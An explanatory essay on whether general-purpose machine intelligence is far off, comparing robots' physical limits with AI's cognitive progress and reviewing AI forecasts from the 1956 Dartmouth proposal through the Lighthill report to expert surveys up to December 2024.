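# Why many engineers and roboticists expect general-purpose machine intelligence to be far off, and how robots compare with insects

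## What is the claim, and what would count as general-purpose machine intelligence?

General-purpose machine intelligence means, roughly, a machine that can do most of the different things people do, instead of one job that its makers prepared it for. Many people who build robots expect it to be a long way off. In a discussion about humanoids, or human-shaped robots, that AIhub (2026) published in November 2026, Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, described the usual case for building them. People design homes and workplaces around human bodies, so a humanoid could take a person's place and use the same tools. Biswas said this presupposes humanoids that function, and "as of today, that is absolutely not the case." Robot makers and their suppliers gave a similar account at a trade summit in Boston in May 2026, according to a news agency report that NDTV carried.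 "For general purpose robots, it will take longer," said Daniel Fan of Innodisk, a parts maker. A general-purpose robot, in this sense, can do many different physical jobs in places that nobody has arranged for it.

Both men were talking about robots, not how soon a program might do the work of an accountant or a mathematician, though people often apply remarks like theirs to AI as a whole. The comparison with insects comes mainly from Rodney Brooks, a former MIT laboratory director and co-creator of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. According to a profile in the Deccan Herald, he noticed in the 1980s that insects had little brainpower but were far more capable than his robots.

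### Three claims that people run together

People who say that machines remain far from general intelligence may mean any of three claims. The physical-work claim is that robots are far from doing people's physical work. The human-level claim is that AI of any kind, including AI without a physical body, is far from human level. The scaling claim is that today's method of training large neural networks on ever more data will not produce general intelligence at any scale.

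Suppose an engineer at a firm that makes robot arms for restaurant kitchens gives an arm's control software to an AI agent and gets back a rewrite that would have taken her a week. The next day, the arm breaks a glass because someone has moved the dish rack. She can believe that robots are decades away from doing a kitchen porter's job, that AI is already about as good as she is at her own, and that the same kind of training will eventually enable the arm to do the porter's job, once somebody has collected enough recordings of hands at work. She accepts the physical-work claim and rejects the other two, which is consistent if she thinks the recordings will take decades to collect.

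Some real people hold views close to hers, including Kai Olav Ellefsen, a roboticist at the University of Oslo. In the Norwegian Digi.no article *Fem grunner til at det ikke finnes virkelig intelligente roboter* ("Five reasons why there are no truly intelligent robots"), he contrasts chatbots that carry out large programming tasks with robots that struggle with simple chores. He hopes that robots, like language models, will cope better with new situations as their training data grow, but he says nobody knows how much data that will take. He is more critical of AI on computers than the engineer is, because he also faults chatbots for being unable to take in new knowledge continuously.

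Brooks goes much further. According to the Deccan Herald, he plans a book on why people will not create intelligence artificially for another 300 years, and he doubts that neural networks are ready to give robots dexterous hands. Other roboticists dispute parts of this. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the robot maker Agility Robotics, told the same newspaper that a general-purpose robot can be worth having well before it has human-level dexterity. This is a disagreement about usefulness, and Velagapudi could be right even if Brooks is right about hands.

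Roitblat (2025) argues for the scaling claim in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. He says people do the hard part of whatever a model seems to achieve. They choose the problem, gather the training data, design the network and write the feedback rules, and the machine only adjusts numbers until its error shrinks. He emphasises "insight problems", which can be solved only by seeing them in a new way. His example asks whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. No arrangement works, because every domino covers one square of each colour and the two missing corners have the same colour. A computer could try one arrangement after another, but this insight makes the search unnecessary. Roitblat wrote that current models can repeat an insight somebody has already published,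 but could not solve an insight problem with no known answer.

That last prediction has not held up, because AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. His list of human contributions has also become shorter. It includes training data and human feedback, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that at the companies with the most advanced models, AI now generates and filters training data and supplies the reward signal in later training. The proofs neither support nor undermine his remaining point, which concerns ill-structured problems such as how to respond to climate change, where people disagree about what the problem is and no test settles whether an answer worked.

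Even if the scaling claim is true, general intelligence may not be far off. Roitblat allows that it may be achievable after inventions that nobody can predict, and such inventions can come early. Concluding that the wait will be long requires a further premise about how slowly new ideas mature. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, by Brooks, offers such a premise. It says that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration, and longer if one step is very hard. This sounds about right for hardware, which people have to build, break and rebuild. It is a less reliable guide to software research, now that AI agents do so much of the work.

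### Which definitions include physical work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the loosest common use, means AI that matches people across most kinds of task. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and Ben Goertzel made it the title of a book, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Definitions have multiplied since, and they differ on whether AGI must be able to do any physical tasks.

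OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not mention bodies. Much paid work is physical, so a strict reading would require robots, but "most" is open to interpretation, and the answer could depend on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described something narrower. In an interview reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said the company was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI and spoke of AI that can do almost any intellectual task people use a computer for.

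*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores this by adapting the tests that psychologists give to people. Ten abilities, among them reasoning, mathematics, long-term memory and visual processing, count for 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though these 2025 results are a poor guide to current models. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. The nearest thing to movement on their list is speed and accuracy in moving a pointer on a screen, so a system with no body could score 100%.

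Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework takes a halfway position. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, it counts physical abilities as making a system more general but doesn't require them. At the other extreme, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine can make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen. Ellefsen mentions a half-joking variant in which a robot is intelligent if it can do this in a hundred different homes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts through machines, calls the demanding version "physical AGI", meaning a system that solves unfamiliar problems in the physical world, across many domains, about as well as capable people do, and that learns new skills without being redesigned for each task.

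Some researchers would drop the term. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is not general. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and handling objects, and poor at much else. An ordinary chess program, for example, beats the best human player. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and they would rather measure how fast a system learns a new task than how many tasks it can already do. That measure would suit robots well, because a machine that needed ten minutes to learn each new kitchen would fail a strict coffee test but still be very useful.

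The choice of definition mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would be amazed if Astra matched every human cognitive ability, and that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties. Walsh and Brockman disagree about cognitive work. A roboticist who says that AGI is decades away because no robot can be trusted in a stranger's kitchen is also counting physical work, and so may not be contradicting Brockman.

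Surveys of experts mostly use two other terms, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as the point at which machines, with no human help, could do every task to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour is the point when the same is true for every occupation. Both definitions require only that someone could build such machines, not that anyone adopts them, and both exclude work where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury.

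Read literally, both terms include physical work, since "every task" covers plumbing and an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Yet the respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but one possibility they raise is that people picture physical manipulation when they read "occupations" and forget it when they read "tasks". If so, many of the HLMI answers are forecasts about computer work. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI differently, for AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task, which excludes physical work.

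### What a robot consists of, and how engineers train one

A robot has sensors, such as cameras and gauges of joint angle or force, and actuators, usually electric motors, that move its parts. The policy is the program that turns sensor readings into commands for the motors. It runs in a loop many times a second, and each command affects the next readings. Engineers used to write this program by hand from the equations of motion, but according to Biswas, most modern humanoids walk with controllers learned by a neural network.

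An autonomous robot does its task without a person steering it or stepping in. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, and viewers can seldom tell from a video which they are watching. 1X launched its household humanoid Neo in October 2025 as ready for consumers, but NDTV reports that a person off to the side was steering it. Waymo's taxis fall in between. They have nobody at the wheel, but Brooks points out in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and that gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers left open.

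People also use teleoperation to train robots. A person demonstrates a task by guiding the robot through it while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands at each moment. Training then adjusts a neural network, called a policy, until it produces nearly the same commands from the same readings. But a small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next error is likely to be larger.

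In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, engineers write a score for success instead of showing the robot what to do. The robot tries movements, and training makes those that led to higher scores more likely. This can take an enormous number of failures, and a real robot can break itself or the objects around it when it fails. Engineers therefore often run the trials in simulation, where a fall does no damage, and then transfer the trained policy to the real robot. Biswas says this transfer is one reason humanoids at RoboCup, the robot football competition, fall over less than they used to. How well the transfer works depends on how closely the simulated physics matches the real world, and slipping, squashing and rubbing are hard to simulate.

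Much of the recent work uses vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Some developers add a world model, a network that has learned from video to predict what will happen next, such as how an object will shift when a hand squeezes it. Whatever the method, a general-purpose robot must generalise, meaning it must succeed with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data. Ellefsen notes that a robot may learn to empty one dishwasher, and asks how many it must train on before it can empty any dishwasher.

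A general-purpose system need not be shaped like a human. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggested in the AIhub discussion that many robots of different forms, working together, might match a person's range of abilities even if no single robot did.

### Where AI stood in December 2026

AI agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous open theorems. Anthropic's own model, Claude, writes more than 90% of the code that the company merges into its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. In July 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concluded that AI had passed the level of human experts on a broad range of well-specified cognitive tasks, and it listed having a body among the advantages that people keep.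 That advantage is clearest in homes. The humanoid Figure 03 can tidy a living room by itself, but Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had yet shown, even as a laboratory demonstration, a robot that can get around just about any American home with its steps and clutter. He says the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide walkways and no people about. Brooks has experience with real homes, having co-founded the company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into them, but he also co-founded Robust.AI, which makes robotic carts for warehouses, so he is not a neutral judge of humanoids.

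## What became of the forecasts made since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop?

Forecasts of human-level AI are as old as the field's name. In August 1955 four scientists asked for money for ten people to spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College, working on what one of them, the mathematician John McCarthy, had named artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate any part of intelligence that was described exactly enough. The four wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They hoped for a significant advance on at least one of these problems that summer, which was optimistic but not absurd.

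The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop said that the computers of the time might be too slow and have too little memory to match the higher functions of the brain. It said the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of those computers. Most researchers spent the next two decades trying to write better programs. The proposal's list of topics included neural networks but not moving around or handling objects.

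Fifty years later, McCarthy said the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the remark in a study of early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. He tracked down many of the original texts for the study.

### Four predictions for 1967

The first well-known forecasts with dates came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic. In a talk Simon gave in 1957, printed in the journal *Operations Research* in 1958, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. By then, they also predicted, most theories in psychology would take the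 form of computer programs or of statements about what such programs are like.

Their evidence was a handful of programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints Simon's list of them. One program learned to tell the letter O from A. Another designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, a third played decent draughts, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music using what Simon believed was Palestrina's counterpoint. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples.

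The 1957 chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games. It took that long largely because the number of possible move sequences grows so quickly. If each player has about thirty legal moves at every turn, there are 900 ways for both to play one move, 810,000 ways for both to play two and 729 million ways for both to play three. A program can skip most of these sequences if it has good heuristics, or rules of thumb, for picking the moves worth examining, but nobody in 1957 could write rules as good as a grandmaster's judgement. Much of the later improvement came from faster machines.

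On a generous reading, the theorem prediction came true in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that mathematicians had failed to answer for some sixty years. Sullivan (1997) chose this example in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, but pointed out that the program proved the theorem without discovering it, because a person had posed the question in the 1930s. The music prediction has no agreed date of fulfilment. Sullivan could not think of a match in 1997, and the wording leaves open how many critics must approve and whether they may know who the composer is.

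The prediction about psychology seems to have been wrong. Computer models of thought became influential, but many psychological theories are still nothing like programs. Simon meant the claim seriously, because he held that a program that simulates human thinking is a theory in the same sense as a set of differential equations in physics. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians, including Richard Bellman, the inventor of dynamic programming.

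Simon stood by all four of his predictions. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange from the year after Deep Blue's win, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That view is defensible if the predictions are judged by what computers would eventually do, but the two whose timing can be measured took four times as long as he forecast.

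These forecasts also rested on a mistaken assumption. Many early researchers believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human thought, according to a 1983 account that Muehlhauser quotes. But as Roitblat explains, the most successful chess programs reduced the game to searching a tree of moves and replies. Chess suits this approach because the rules fix every legal move and both players can see the whole position. Deep Blue's win therefore did little to help anyone build a machine that could draft a sick-leave policy, Simon's own example of a problem without clear rules.

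### Simon's twenty years and Minsky's generation

Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often cite his 1965 book for it, but the line first appeared in a 1960 essay, so the deadline was 1980. As worded, the forecast covers physical work as well as thinking, and it failed for both.

The rest of the passage, which Muehlhauser reprints, is more careful. Simon distinguished what machines would be able to do from what employers would use them for. To predict the second, he used comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. Someone who is worse than a machine at everything can still have a job where the gap is smallest. Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in adapting flexibly to rough surroundings, as in some manual work and operating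 earth-moving equipment, and in some face-to-face services.

Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes another part of the essay, where Simon names three human strengths: general problem-solving, flexible use of the hands and senses, and use of the legs on rough as well as smooth ground. Langlois thought the essay had held up remarkably well. Its claims about hands and legs still hold up, but people's lead in general problem-solving has shrunk a great deal since 2002.

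Marvin Minsky, one of the four people who proposed the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is twenty-five or thirty years, his forecast was due by the mid-1990s. It was wrong, because no program at that time could hold a sensible conversation about a newspaper article. The clumsiness of robots does not count against the forecast, since he was writing about intellect.

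Minsky probably never made the more extreme forecast often attributed to him. Darrach (1970) reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying so, and there are good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described demonstrations that one of the robot's engineers said never took place. By the late 1970s, McCarthy was giving reporters ranges too wide to be useful as forecasts. In 1978, for example, he said domestic robots were five to 500 years away.

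The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his first date. In 1962 he also suggested that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he thought, a machine with a baby's intelligence would just cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's intelligence only a little more again. AI has since reached research mathematics without anyone first building a machine with a lizard's intelligence.

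Claude Shannon, another of the Dartmouth proposers, was more cautious. In 1961 he said that pattern recognition, judgement and insight were unusually hard for computers. He rightly suspected that they would need a new type of machine in which no single component had a simple job that anyone could describe, which is a fair description of a modern neural network. But in 1963 he correctly predicted that simulated nerve cells would do nothing spectacular for a decade or two. His reason was that the networks of the day had a few thousand cells at most, while he put the brain's total at ten billion (it is closer to 86 billion).

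In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists were asked when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said within twenty years, 32% said twenty to fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty. The largest group therefore did not expect it before 2022. This result conflicts with the claim that experts in general thought at the time that human-level AI was close.

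### Robots in prepared rooms

The robot in Darrach's article was Shakey, which engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built and improved between 1966 and 1972. It was a tall box on wheels with a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors, linked by radio to a large computer. The computer stored a model of Shakey's surroundings as a list of logical statements, such as which room a box was in and which two rooms a door joined.

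Shakey used a planner called STRIPS to decide what to do. For each action, programmers had written down what must be true beforehand, what the action would make true and what it would make false. For example, Shakey had to be next to a box before pushing it, and afterwards the box would be in the new place and no longer in the old one. Given a goal, the planner searched for an action that would achieve it, then treated any unmet condition of that action as a new goal. It repeated this until the remaining conditions already held in the room. This method works well as long as the statements are true and there are not too many of them.

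The engineers prepared Shakey's rooms to suit it. They gave it flat floors, good lighting and a few large, plain blocks, and fitted dark skirting boards so that its camera could pick out where the wall met the floor. Shakey could not have coped with a student's bedroom, because nobody could write a program that reliably turned a picture of clothes on a chair into logical statements, and a planner cannot plan around an object that is missing from its model. Darrach imagined Shakey exploring the Moon for months without instructions, but a historian of AI whom Muehlhauser quotes says it could barely get down a straight corridor.

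Robot arms had the same limitation. In *The tricky challenge of making machines that see* (MIT Technology Review, 1968), Minsky described a camera, a computer and an arm that together could find blocks on a table, sort them by size and stack them into a tower. This was an achievement, and nobody had to tell the arm each step. But blocks have straight edges and flat faces, and they keep their shape when gripped.

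The Stanford Cart shows how much computing it took to see even a simple room. Hans Moravec, a doctoral student, programmed this camera on wheels in the 1970s to find its way around obstacles. At each stop the camera slid along a short rail and took nine pictures. The computer picked out distinctive spots in one picture, searched for them in the other eight, and used how far each spot had shifted to calculate its distance. It then planned a path, and the Cart rolled forward about a metre. Each metre took ten to fifteen minutes, nearly all of it computing, so a twenty-metre course among chairs took about five hours. Outdoors, shadows moved while the computer was working, which caused errors in the positions it calculated. Rodney Brooks, a student at Stanford at the time, later built insect-like robots that worked without a detailed map.

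### The Lighthill report and the funding cuts

By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was getting more and more applications for AI research, and it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading handwriting or translating languages. Category C was the use of computer models to study the brain. Category B, the "bridge" between them, consisted mainly of building robots.

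Lighthill approved of A and C in principle but thought little of B. He defined a robot as a device that mimics human functions without trying to replace people in useful work, which excluded factory machines. On that definition, building robots is worth funding only if it helps automation or brain science, and Lighthill thought it had not helped either very much. He wondered how much of the appeal came from Frankenstein and science fiction. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he found attempts to combine hand-eye coordination with common-sense problem-solving entirely disappointing.

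Lighthill's main technical argument was about combinatorial explosion, the same growth that made chess hard. A robot with ten possible actions at each step has a thousand possible three-step plans, but ten billion ten-step plans. A computer that checked a million plans a second would get through the ten-step plans in under three hours, but would need more than thirty years for the fifteen-step plans. More objects in the room mean more actions to choose from, and a longer job means more steps, so a method that works for three blocks on a table may be useless in a kitchen. Programs worked only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the particular problem, which Lighthill took as a sign that general methods had failed.

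McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The Dartmouth proposal supports this, since it calls trying every possible answer in order inefficient and asks for a theory of how to do better. McCarthy also thought Lighthill had misunderstood the field's purpose, which was to study problem-solving itself, whether done by a brain or a machine. But he conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general heuristics, and that some inventors of general schemes for intelligence had published forecasts that could have come true only if the schemes had worked as they hoped.

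McCarthy was a better judge of robotics than Lighthill. Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems for aircraft, which had been developed without AI. McCarthy answered that they worked because radio signals gave the exact position of a straight, clear runway. He said that landing on an unmarked dirt strip, where there might be cows or potholes, would need AI, and that driving a car in an uncontrolled environment would be harder still. He said AI was not nearly ready for it.

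McCarthy and Lighthill were both unreliable forecasters. McCarthy bet £250 that chess programs would be better than experienced amateurs by 1978, and lost. He also thought master-level chess would probably need programs that understood general patterns of play, but programs reached that level mainly through faster search. Lighthill expected that within twenty-five years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain modelling would join biology and psychology, and robot building would die out, but robot building continued. He classed speech recognition and machine translation as automation and called progress in both very disappointing. Neural networks now do both jobs, and they grew partly out of the brain modelling that he expected to leave the field.

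The report badly damaged British academics' and funders' confidence in AI, and Britain made no major new investment in the field until the early 1980s. According to a textbook account that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support at all but two universities. American funders cut back for other reasons. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon, and the government cancelled its translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not compute certain things, and money for that research also dried up. A law called the Mansfield Amendment then pushed the Pentagon's research agency towards projects with a military purpose.

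People now call this period the first AI winter, but Nils Nilsson, one of Shakey's builders, described the decade from about 1975 as "boomtimes" because practical applications appealed to funders.

### Expert systems and the second decline

Those applications were mostly expert systems. Engineers built one by interviewing a specialist and turning the answers into hundreds or thousands of rules of the form "if this is true, then do that". A separate program chained the rules to reach a conclusion. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called R1 to check that customers' orders contained all the right parts, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers in 1981, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in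 1980 to billions in 1988. The book *Machinery of the Mind* describes an AI convention in Austin, Texas, where scientists had come to discuss their research and some companies in the exhibition hall acted as if intelligent companions had nearly arrived.

Older researchers were uneasy. At a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott warned colleagues to keep expectations in check or face an "AI winter", a phrase researchers have used ever since. Minsky and Roger Schank told *Fortune* that the new systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper.

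The warnings were sound. An expert system could draw only on what people had typed in. Specialists could not always explain how they made decisions, rules that worked separately could conflict when combined, and engineers had to keep rewriting them as products and procedures changed. Outside its narrow subject, a system could give a ridiculous answer with no sign that anything was wrong. Many firms found that upkeep cost more than it was worth, and ordinary workstations undercut the specialised computers that some systems ran on. The market began to shrink in the late 1980s.

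Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was about useful narrow products. Investors lost money on expert systems because a product disappointed them, so the episode does not count as a failed forecast of general intelligence. The database of forecasts he examined contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power. So for most of the two decades after 1973, few experts told the public that general AI was close.

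### What changed in 2012

Researchers eventually moved beyond hand-written rules by returning to neural networks, an idea from the Dartmouth list that most researchers had given up on. Minsky and Papert's results applied to networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. People knew that networks with more layers could do more but did not know how to train them. Several people independently developed a solution, backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it in proportion. The method became widely known in the 1980s, but for another twenty-five years there was too little data and computing power to show what it could do.

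In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in an annual contest to name the objects in photographs. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures using two graphics processors, without writing any rules about what each object looks like. Each program could make five guesses per picture. Theirs missed the right answer about 15% of the time, and the next best entry missed it about 26% of the time.

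Training also helped with the combinatorial explosion. In the board game Go, a player often has around 250 possible moves, far too many for the kind of search Deep Blue used. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one network to suggest a few promising moves and another to judge who was winning. These were heuristics in McCarthy's sense, but the networks had learned them from millions of positions. AlphaGo made it much harder to argue, as Lighthill had, that people had to put the knowledge in by hand for every new problem.

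The same approach, with far more text and computing power, produced the language models behind today's AI agents. It also changed robots. A modern robot can judge the distance to everything in view many times a second, a job that took the Cart a quarter of an hour.

### Always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years off. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this on a database of 257 published predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for a machine that could match human mental performance. The test did not cover robots' physical skills. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year given a 50% chance. Vaguer phrases such as "during this century" required judgement.

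The predicted dates varied widely, and experts' dates were often fifty years apart. But there was a cluster 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which held 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled expert and 13 of the other 33. That distance is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that nobody can check the prediction until late in the forecaster's career. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala's data did not support the theory that people expect AI to arrive just before they die, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

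Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had almost certainly misread a column in the spreadsheet, and both of them agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or an argument, but they took it to record whether the person was an expert. As a result, Brooks, Moravec, Good and two others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

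Armstrong also sorted the predictions by what the forecasters worked on. Of the predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% had a horizon of 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

The sample has other problems. The Singularity Institute, which had the database compiled, existed because its founders took the prospect of superhuman AI seriously. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with 65 predictions, after the removal of duplicates and doubtful entries. About 70% of these came from three groups of people, including a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s. People who volunteered a prediction in public tended to give a date about ten years earlier than similar people who answered surveys, presumably because people who expect little progress for a century seldom publicize their forecasts. All six predictions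 from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, that would happen one time in 64, so the pioneers probably were more optimistic than later forecasters.

The fifteen failures are also less damning than they look. By 2012 a prediction could have failed only if its date had already passed, so the failures had to be predictions that were made early or looked only a few years ahead. If someone predicted in 2012 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away, the predicted date falls between 2028 and 2037, so nobody can judge that prediction yet.

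### What the early failures prove

The forecasts made since 1956 are good evidence that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to dates. One reason, according to Armstrong and Sotala, is that experts develop good judgement where they quickly find out whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI have had no such feedback. Anything that needs a new idea is especially hard to schedule. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close.

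Sceptics get no more feedback on their forecasts than enthusiasts do, so there is no more reason to trust their dates. In April 2020 Conversable Economist reviewed Simon and Newell's talk and concluded that machines were still a considerable distance from handling the range of problems that people can. That was reasonable at the time, but within about six years AI agents were doing a large share of the programming at the companies that make them.

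The failed early forecasts are weak evidence that today's forecasts predict general AI too soon. There were only a few, and they came from people who knew each other and relied on the same approach, so the failures are closer to one mistake than to half a dozen independent ones. The evidence would be stronger if experts had kept promising general AI every few years after that, but on the whole they did not.

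It is more useful to ask why the forecasts failed and whether the same causes still apply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took a similar approach in 1965, arguing that the methods of the day could not produce human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser judges him largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that a task was impossible for a digital computer when his argument covered only computers programmed in the style of the 1960s. Engineers who say today that neural networks will never do something risk making the same mistake.

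Earlier forecasts about work done on a computer failed mainly because people had to write the knowledge in by hand and because search without good judgement takes too long. Training has solved much of both problems. A forecast that machines will soon do this kind of work could still be wrong, but some other obstacle would have to stand in the way, and anyone who doubts the forecast should be able to name that obstacle.

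Robots no longer need a quarter of an hour to see a chair, and driverless taxis operate in some of the uncontrolled traffic McCarthy had in mind, though they arrived later than many companies had promised. But most robots still work best in places arranged for them, as Shakey did, so one of the old causes of failure remains for physical work. A roboticist who expects a long wait for this reason does not need the failed forecasts of the 1960s as support, because anyone can check the limitation by putting a robot in a house it has never seen.

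## How far off do experts now say it is, and how good have their forecasts been?

Ten years ago most experts expected a long wait, and roboticists were barely more cautious than AI researchers. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) surveyed 101 roboticists, 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. He asked when there would be a 50% chance that a computer could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2065 among roboticists, 2061 among AI researchers and 2039 among the readers.

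A four-year gap means little when the wait is more than forty years. Walsh's respondents also had to pick from a short list of dates that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and he estimated the medians by interpolating between them, so a small difference in the 2060s may not be real. For a 10% chance, the roboticists gave an earlier date than the AI researchers, 2033 rather than 2035. Walsh also asked everyone which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. On average the roboticists picked 29, the AI researchers 31 and the readers between 36 and 37. The readers' higher count is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference between the two groups of experts could easily be.

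Walsh also describes a March 2016 poll in which Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) about superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, including Brooks, 67.5% said it was more than 25 years away and 25% said it would never come. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than human-level AI, so some of them may have expected human-level AI much sooner. Still, most experts in both fields seem to have thought in 2017 that machines were decades away from doing most people's jobs.

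### AI researchers have moved their dates closer

Since then AI researchers have changed their answers a great deal. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked them nearly the same questions four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first round, in 2016, when 352 authors from two machine learning conferences replied. Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, when the Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised it in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

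| Survey | Researchers | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

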